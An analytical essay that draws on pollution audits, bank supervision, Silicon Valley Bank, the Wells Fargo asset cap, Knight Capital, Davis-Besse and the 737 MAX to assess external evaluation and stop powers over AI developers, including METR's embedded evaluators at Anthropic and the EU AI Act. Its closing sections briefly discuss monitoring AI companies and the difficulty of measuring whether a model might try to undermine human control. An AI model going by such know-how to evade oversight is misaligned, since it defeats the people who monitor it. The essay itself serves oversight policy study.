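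Readers with little influence of their own can sometimes use an authority's. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now show the race and income of applicants. Community groups used the data to accuse particular banks of discrimination. The groups could not make a bank lend, but regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asks permission to merge. Researchers have observed that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Home loans to black borrowers rose by 94 per cent between 1993 and 2000, although low interest rates, a strong economy and government-backed loans also contributed. Fung and colleagues rated this system highly effective, but doubted that the community groups would have had enough power without the regulators' support.

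## What audits and inspections change, and when findings are ignored

An inspection can fail because the inspector misses a problem or because nobody acts on the findings. The harm continues either way, so outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. More skilful inspectors help only with the first kind of failure. Field experiments in India, Indonesia and Brazil have tested both kinds, and official inquiries have looked for both in the Madoff fraud and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

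### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to send the state regulator an independent audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution in its smoke and waste water. Regulators, auditors and factories told researchers that the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

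*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed these terms for two years at about half of 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

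Under the old terms, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than a very good result would have. Auditors on the new terms were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once were more truthful at the factories with the new terms, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

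The factories with the new terms then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories cut it most. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters. The regulator had done little with the old audits because it did not believe them, and industry had gone to court to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator never followed them up. More truthful audits gave the regulator a reason to use powers it already had.

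The factories received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weaker alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even if some readings were repeated.

### Independent examiners who missed a fraud

Independent inspectors can still fail. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, paid existing clients with new clients' money for decades and confessed only in December 2008. By then the SEC had conducted three examinations and two investigations of his firm and had received several detailed complaints about it. The SEC inspector general's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the examiners, but it also found that they had never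 done a thorough and competent investigation.

A simple check would have exposed Madoff. He claimed to be trading shares and options worth billions of dollars, and other institutions would have had records of any real trades. The SEC had the legal authority to check his claims with others, but its staff relied mainly on what he told them. In one examination, they drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. When they caught Madoff in contradictions, they often accepted his explanations.

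### Why doubling inspections achieved little

While reforming the audits in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues also ran the experiment that doubled the regulator's own inspections. Compliance rose only slightly, even though the factories that received extra visits were, according to an early version of the study, more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards.

The main reason was that the regulator seldom imposed a costly penalty on a factory that was slightly over the limit. It saved those penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra visits did not find more of them. The visits raised the chance of detection (p in the deterrence formula) mostly for factories where the chance of action after detection (q) was close to zero. A manager who received a citation but no penalty had little reason to buy better filters.

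The extra visits found so few extreme polluters because the researchers had assigned them at random. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

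This is good evidence for letting inspectors decide where to look. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and an inspector who visits only existing suspects will not discover new ones. In the audit experiment, random checks also kept auditors honest, because nobody could predict which readings the engineers would repeat. An evaluator inside an AI company could use both methods, following its own suspicions and reading a random sample of the company's internal transcripts.

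### Audits with legal consequences

Audits have had clearer effects on officials who steal public money, who can face prosecution as well as a bad report. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages building roads with government money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects, but Olken arranged for some villages to learn before construction that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending had little effect on average.

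Much money still went missing in the villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found a lot of faulty paperwork but seldom enough evidence to prosecute anyone. An audit therefore does not guarantee punishment, although the possibility of punishment apparently made some officials more careful.

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced corruption by 8 per cent and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 per cent.

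The auditors also published their findings, so corruption could have fallen because voters replaced corrupt mayors or because mayors feared losing an election. Avis and colleagues built a model of mayors' decisions to separate these explanations from others, and attributed most of the reduction to mayors' expectation of non-electoral consequences, chiefly legal ones. The 8 per cent figure is fairly reliable because of the lottery, but the estimate of how much was due to voters and how much to courts depends on the model's assumptions.

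### How resident bank examiners work

Bank supervision comes closer than any of these audits to permanent inspection. The US Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. The examiners meet managers regularly and read internal risk reports throughout the year, which the Fed calls continuous monitoring. They also examine particular subjects in depth, sometimes at several banks at once to compare them. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

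When bank examiners discover a problem, they tell the bank to fix it by recording a supervisory finding, which is not a legal order. They call an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and a more urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention".

Every year the examiners also rate the bank. Large banking groups receive separate ratings for capital, for liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it), and for governance and controls. The four possible ratings, from best to worst, are "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" and "Deficient-2". The bank may not publish its ratings or the examiners' findings, but managers still care about them because a bad rating can prevent a banking group from buying other companies or entering new lines of business.

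If a bank doesn't fix a problem, the examiners can propose a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank commits to fixing it. The next step up is a formal order, which regulators can enforce with fines. In 2022, a Deficient-1 rating created a presumption that the Fed would take at least informal action.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales, and the next day depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. The state regulator closed it on 10 March.

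The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. Those 31 were three times the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, a trade body for credit unions. The Fed's review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about the ones they had found (Federal Reserve, 2023).

| Date | What the examiners did |
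|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2021 | Rated the bank "satisfactory" overall and its liquidity "strong" every year |
| July 2021 | A new team was due to take over, because the bank had passed $100 billion in assets |
| Autumn 2021 | Considered rating governance Deficient-1, but waited |
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
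| 17 August 2022 | Rated governance Deficient-1, then planned a memorandum of understanding |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closed with the memorandum still in draft |

The examiners knew less about the coming failure than their 31 open findings suggest. Around a dozen of the findings concerned information technology and security, including the oldest, from June 2019. Only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk, and the examiners issued it less than four months before the bank failed. In August 2022 they had still rated the bank's handling of market risk satisfactory. They were better informed about liquidity, and in their December warning they reported that clients had already withdrawn a net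 $49 billion that year, an eighth of all client balances.

The Federal Reserve interviewed its staff to find out why they had moved slowly. Many described pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. No written policy required this, but staff felt that the burden of proof had shifted from the bank to them. In autumn 2021 they held back the Deficient-1 rating partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. That year they also told the bank to expect a memorandum on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

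The 2022 memorandum took a long time because supervisors in San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and the Californian regulator all helped draft it, and some of them wondered whether to wait for the results of further examinations.

Staff shortages and a rule change added to the delay. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37 per cent while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3 per cent. The San Francisco Fed obtained approval for a team of 20 at Silicon Valley Bank but had only 15 people in place by December 2022. In 2018 the Fed had also raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which postponed that supervision of the bank by at least three years. According to the interviews, Fed leaders also worried that examiners would apply the stricter requirements before the bank reached the new threshold.

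A second layer of inspection did not help either. Officials in Washington assess the regional supervisors every year, and from 2019 to 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of banks this size "strong" or "effective". In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank.

The Fed was reviewing its own conduct, and Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter supervision than his predecessor had. The review acknowledges that the effect of the change in culture is hard to judge. The dates are firmer evidence. Almost seven months passed between the Deficient-1 rating and the failure without even an informal agreement in force. An agreement in September 2022 might have come too late anyway, because the bonds had already lost value and selling them would have turned paper losses into real ones. The better opportunity was in November 2021, when examiners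 had already found the liquidity weaknesses but interest rates had not yet begun to rise.

The Fed had the right to inspect Silicon Valley Bank and the right to give it orders, so the weak point was its willingness to give those orders. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners look at future risks as well as financial indicators. This may help examiners see a danger earlier, but it does not settle how much evidence they need before they act.

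### Fewer examiners and fewer findings

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that examiners do make a difference, though the case of Silicon Valley Bank might suggest otherwise. In 1983, the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not want to move, and examinations in the region's five states fell sharply until the office could replace them.

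The rules stayed the same, but savings institutions in the region grew faster and made riskier loans than similar institutions elsewhere. Many later failed, at great cost to the government. Texas also had an oil and property bust, so the failures are harder to attribute to supervision than the earlier risky lending is. Still, the study suggests that routine examination restrains banks, though nobody notices the effect while examinations continue. Counting ignored findings misses this effect because it leaves out the risks that managers never took.

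American regulators have narrowed what examiners look for. In October 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which share bank supervision with the Fed, proposed to issue matters requiring attention only for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and for violations of law. The following month, the Fed published instructions for its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

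The Fed also changed its ratings so that a large banking group with a single Deficient-1 can count as well managed, and it dropped the presumption of enforcement action. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one Deficient-1 in August 2022, so under the new rule that rating alone would not have removed its well-managed status.

Supporters of the changes can point out that the bank had many findings on information technology but only one on interest rates. Examiners with fewer minor findings to follow up might have noticed the bonds sooner. But the three urgent findings of May 2022 concerned the board, risk management and internal audit, and all three turned out to be serious weaknesses. Poor governance usually becomes visible before it causes losses, so an examiner who has to show probable financial harm may have to wait until the losses appear.

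### Embedded AI evaluators and bank examiners

Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison outright in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemic written before the terms of the October agreement were known. Some parts of the comparison are sound, as the table shows.

| Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
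|---|---|
| Work with the bank throughout the year | Six staff in Anthropic's offices |
| See internal records and meet managers | Similar access, by agreement |
| Have a legal right to this access | No counterpart |
| Compare several banks | Partial, since METR also works with OpenAI |
| Apply a published manual and a common rating scale | No settled equivalent |
| Issue findings that the bank has to address | Recommendations only |
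| Give ratings that can restrict the bank's business | No counterpart |
| Can escalate to formal orders | No counterpart |
| Keep findings confidential | METR publishes, after redactions |

METR's nearest equivalent to a supervisory finding is a published criticism with a recommendation. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended a larger one with more detailed answers. METR also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. Bank supervisors likewise handle most problems without a formal order. But a bank that ignores a finding can expect a worse rating or an order, while Anthropic could expect only another critical review if it ignored METR's recommendation.

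Access by agreement can be as wide as access by law while relations are good. For another review, which METR published on 20 October under older terms, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this restraint, but it could have acted differently if the review had been more damaging, and an evaluator who knows that may write more cautiously.

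The Gujarat experiment suggests practical tests of an evaluator's independence. In that experiment, someone other than the factory chose the auditor, paid the auditor and repeated some of the measurements. Anthropic itself chose METR, though it pays METR no fee, and Anthropic's redactions make METR's work hard for other researchers to repeat.

METR had one partial check on Anthropic's figures in November. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimated acceleration in benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The Madoff case shows why evaluators should look for outside comparisons like this one, even when they have no reason to suspect fraud.

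Gyges adds that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR did criticise Anthropic's public wording in its November reports, which is evidence that it can be critical despite these ties, but an evaluator with fewer ties might have been harsher.

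Small teams are another weakness. A team of six at Anthropic is less than half the size of the one that failed to get Silicon Valley Bank's problems fixed in time, and Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35. A small team can study one question well, as METR did in the autumn, but it cannot continuously monitor a company with thousands of employees.

Bank examiners also have clearer standards than AI evaluators, because they can compare a bank's capital and cash with requirements that apply to every large bank. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Without a standard, a company can answer an unwelcome finding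 by saying that the evaluator used the wrong test. An evaluator with the power to give orders would face the same objection, perhaps in court. This is less of a problem for simple facts, such as whether a company carried out a test it had promised.

AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners. Anyone can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic, but depositors and investors could not read the 31 findings on Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators keep bank ratings secret partly because a bad one could start a run that destroys the bank. Customers who stop using a model do not cause that kind of collapse, so an AI company has less reason to withhold a poor assessment, although it may still need to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

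Confidential findings about a bank go in full to an authority that can act on them, but no public authority is entitled to see what Anthropic removed from METR's report. White refused to give it to the British parliamentary committee that asked for it. The officials who might one day have to give an order have not seen the evidence that METR's staff saw, and METR's staff have no power to give one themselves.

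## What powers to restrict and stop have done in other fields

The Federal Reserve had the power to inspect Silicon Valley Bank and give it orders, but it acted too late. Lenders, safety regulators and trading firms hold similar combinations of rights. Some have acted within a day and others have waited months, depending largely on how much they knew and who would bear the losses from a stop.

### Lenders and broken covenants

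When a bank lends to a company, the contract usually contains financial covenants, which are promises to keep certain figures in the company's accounts within limits. A company might promise to keep its net worth above $1 billion. It typically reports the figure every quarter and must tell the lender at once if the figure falls below the limit. The lender may then demand the whole loan back, even if the company has never missed a payment.

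Lenders rarely do this, but they use the threat of it to bargain. In 2005 Digital Generation Systems, an American company, broke a limit on its debt. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved what it could spend on equipment and buildings, according to *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009). The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

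When a company breaks a loan covenant, its lender can intervene. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) separated the effect of this power from the effect of the company's troubles by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's threshold. For example, if a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion has broken it and one with $1.05 billion has not, but the two otherwise differ little. After a breach, investment fell by about 1 per cent of the company's capital per quarter, to 13 per cent less than before the breach.

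The fall was 2.3 per cent of capital where there was only one lender, but 0.3 per cent where a large group shared the loan. It was also much larger when the lender had not dealt with the company before. Chava and Roberts infer that lenders intervene most where they have least reason to trust the managers. A single lender may also act more forcefully because it does not have to persuade other lenders.

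Lenders also influence who runs the company. Nini and colleagues found that the chance of a chief executive being forced out rose from about 1.5 per cent per quarter before a breach to roughly 4 per cent in the quarter after it. Operating cash flow, which had been falling for more than a year before the breach, then recovered, and shareholders earned about 5 per cent a year more than the risk of their shares would predict. The economists tested whether companies that would have recovered anyway could explain the improvement, and concluded that they could not.

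Loan covenants let lenders act early. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) report that between 10 and 20 per cent of companies are in breach of a covenant in any given year, and that most of these companies are far from bankruptcy. The lender and borrower agree on the limits before any dispute arises, and a lender that waits to act risks its own money.

Even so, the lender relies on the borrower's accounts, which managers can manipulate, and it protects its loan rather than the public. The method also requires a figure that both sides measure the same way. Chava and Roberts studied only limits on net worth and on short-term assets relative to short-term debts, partly because the definition of "debt" varies from loan to loan. An AI regulator could likewise announce a test score that triggers restrictions, but developers could dispute the test more easily than a borrower can dispute its net worth.

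### The cap on Wells Fargo

Between 2002 and 2016, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, to meet sales targets. Two regulators issued orders against the bank in September 2016. The Federal Reserve had also told it to correct weaknesses in its risk management, and the bank had not fully done so. On 2 February 2018, the Fed prohibited the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

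The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied this limit to Wells Fargo's average assets over two consecutive quarters. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans as long as that average stayed within the limit. It agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

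To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management, and the Fed had to accept them. The bank then had to carry out the plans and pay for an independent review that satisfied the Fed. The cap stayed until the Fed confirmed in writing that the bank had done all this. The burden of proof was therefore on Wells Fargo, whereas examiners at Silicon Valley Bank felt that they had to prove a problem before acting.

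The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the independent review, and the chief executive, Tim Sloan, suggested that the bank might satisfy the Fed by then. He later moved his estimate to 2019 and resigned in March of that year. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect on 30 May 2025, more than seven years after the cap began. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, after a second independent review.

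Wells Fargo's market value fell from nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion five years later, while Bank of America's fell by 12 per cent, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* The scandals and other penalties contributed to Wells Fargo's fall, as well as the asset cap. Research by the economist Siddharth Vij and a colleague, which Muccigrosso (2025) describes in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, gives a better measure of the cap's own effect. They estimate that Wells Fargo lost 2.2 per cent of all bank deposits because of the cap. The bank kept household deposits and gave up larger corporate ones, many of which went to regional banks.

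The Fed adjusted the cap when it threatened to hurt other people. During the pandemic, the Fed stopped counting emergency loans to small businesses towards the cap, as Dodd Frank Update reported.

People still disagree about whether the cap worked. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision. Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees, wanted the Fed to restore the cap or break up the bank. In a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), they listed three cases of alleged law-breaking in the previous nine months. One was a lawsuit that also named two other large banks, so it is weak evidence about Wells Fargo in particular. They also cited a survey in which 84 per cent of branch workers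 worried about pressure to sell, although a group set up by a trade union carried it out.

Greg Baer, who led the banks' trade association, instead asked how stopping Wells Fargo from opening branches made it any safer. David Zaring, a law professor, told American Banker that regulators could accuse almost any bank of poor risk management, and called the Fed's handling of the cap "problematically untransparent". Warren and Waters asked for five years of the bank's examination reports, which are confidential but might show whether Wells Fargo had improved.

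The cap held the bank's attention for longer than a fine would have, because its cost to the bank grew with every quarter of delay. The Fed had to do very little to maintain it. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at another bank regulator, said the Fed would probably be content to leave it in place indefinitely. A restriction that takes little work to maintain is therefore easier to keep than one that takes a lot, whether or not it is still needed.

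### Formal orders against other banks

Nobody can observe how Wells Fargo would have behaved without the cap, but researchers can compare thousands of smaller cases. *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2013) covers 3,688 formal actions that American regulators took against 2,658 banks between 2000 and 2010. It compares these banks with others over the year before and the year after each action.

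The published version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, reports that punished banks reduced their risky assets and their share of bad loans but did not build up more capital, which absorbs losses. Early actions helped banks become sounder, while actions that came after a long decline did less for their capital ratios. This is only moderately strong evidence for acting early, because a bank that regulators punish late is usually already in worse condition.

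The working paper also separated actions over weak internal controls from actions over capital, bad loans and cash. Regulators tended to act on weak internal controls in good time, and these actions restrained risk without weakening the bank. They tended to act late on capital, bad loans and cash, and the banks remained unstable afterwards. Recent changes to American bank supervision may encourage regulators to wait until poor governance produces financial losses, and these findings count against doing so.

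Formal orders can also hurt a bank's customers and the local economy. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019), in *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits*, found that deposits fell by 8.5 per cent in the year after an order. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* examined severe orders against banks that served a single local market, and found that lending shrank and unemployment in the county rose for a time.

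### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, could stop its own trading system at any moment without anyone's permission. On 1 August 2012 it took about 45 minutes to do so and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require anyone to check. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order.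 But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, and never retested Power Peg.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without counting the trades it had already made. Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. Several systems fed the account, so staff could not tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

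Engineers then tried to find the fault while the program was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did most of the trading in them, so some other investors paid too much or received too little.

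The SEC had adopted its market-access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. A broker that connects directly to an exchange must have controls that block any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit before the order reaches the market. The controls must also block orders that have an obviously wrong price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

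The rule requires brokers to manage the risks of market access but does not specifically mention a stop button. The SEC concluded from this requirement that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had no such guidance and no procedure for halting SMARS. The technology was available, since Knight had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm.

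Knight had also inspected its own controls. Its compliance staff listed them and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After another system lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that system but did not check its others. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, far less than it had lost when SMARS malfunctioned.

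An automatic limit would have stopped the orders before anyone understood the fault. This makes such limits attractive for AI agents, which can also act faster than people can diagnose a problem. However, a limit that is too low will interrupt legitimate work, and staff who see many false alarms may raise it or switch it off.

### The order that the nuclear regulator did not issue

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can order them to shut down. It also stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, including Davis-Besse in Ohio. In early 2001, engineers at a plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. A crack all the way around a nozzle could break it off and let cooling water escape.

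That August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down on 16 February and to take precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

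In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water. The lining held, so the delay endangered people but injured no one. The acid had been eating away the steel for years, so a shutdown in December would have revealed much the same hole.

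The NRC had not known about the hole when it drafted its order, which concerned cracks. But there had been signs of a leak. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the vessel, and staff had to keep replacing air filters clogged with rust. The NRC's resident inspectors had seen some of these signs without recognising what they meant. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the problem. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company around $600 million.

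The NRC's inspector general investigated why the agency had not used its power and concluded in December 2002 that the decision was largely meant to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of danger, although its own standard called for reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this and said the staff had decided on safety grounds. Even on his account, the staff relied on a risk estimate that used FirstEnergy's information, and the agency had little guidance on when to order a shutdown.

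### Grounding the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Within ten days the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told airlines to revise their instructions to pilots. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

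On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Afterwards, national authorities had much the same evidence but acted on different days.

| Date | Authority | Evidence it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off |
| 12 March | United Kingdom and European Union | The same similarity, with no flight-recorder data to rule out a common cause |
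| 13 March | Canada | Satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths |
| 13 March | United States | Improved satellite data and wreckage from the crash site |

China grounded the aircraft less than a day after the crash. On 12 March the FAA still said it had found no basis for doing so. None of the authorities had data from the flight recorders. The FAA wanted evidence connecting the crashes before grounding the aircraft, whereas China and the Europeans grounded it because they could not rule out a connection.

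No other 737 MAX crashed during the FAA's two extra days, so that delay did no harm. The more serious delay was the four months after the first accident, when the FAA had its own estimate of the danger. By then, Indonesian crash investigators had described how the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but they had no power to ground it. The FAA expected pilots to recognise the fault and switch off the system. The crew in Ethiopia tried to do this but did not regain control.

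The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing's direct costs came to about $20 billion. The plane's MCAS flight-control software now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. Passenger flights in China resumed only in January 2023, more than two years after those in the United States. Some observers suspected that trade disputes had prolonged the Chinese ban, and an authority does bear less of the cost when the product it stops is foreign.

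### Why stops come late

The losses from a stop are immediate and easy to attribute, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. If the NRC had shut Davis-Besse in December and found only small cracks, FirstEnergy could have blamed the agency for weeks of lost income. A lender, by contrast, loses its own money by waiting, which probably explains much of its speed.

Doubt delays a stop most when the authority requires proof before acting. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a stop when the expected harm is weighed against the losses from stopping. A regulator that waits until it is nearly certain ignores this, as the NRC's inspector general thought the NRC had done. Requiring proof also favours the operator, which knows more about its own product and can usually raise another question.

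The FAA and the regulators of Davis-Besse depended on companies that had misled them. An honest account might have led them to act, so it is harder to blame their caution alone. A power to stop therefore needs a source of information that the operator does not control, such as the satellite data that Canada and the United States had in 2019. Knight could not blame anyone outside the firm. It had all the relevant data, but its staff could not interpret the data quickly enough.

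Famous failures make stop powers look slower than they are, because official inquiries usually follow disasters and nobody investigates an accident that an early order prevented. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987, about a week after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, evidence that needed no engineering analysis.

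The FAA also acted quickly when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. Nobody died, but the next day, before anyone knew why the panel had come loose, the agency grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. Inspectors could check each aircraft separately, so each one that passed could return to service without waiting for Boeing to redesign anything.

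## What AI laws and agreements let outsiders see and stop

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX 9 within a day because American law already gave it that power. Few authorities have a comparable power over AI models. The European Commission gained such a power only in August 2026, and American AI rules rely mostly on publication, voluntary testing and the companies' own boards.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

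The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the products that contain them. The company that puts a model on the market, called its provider, must document the model and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

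The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and written answers. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access through its usual programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article does not mention the model's weights, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover them.

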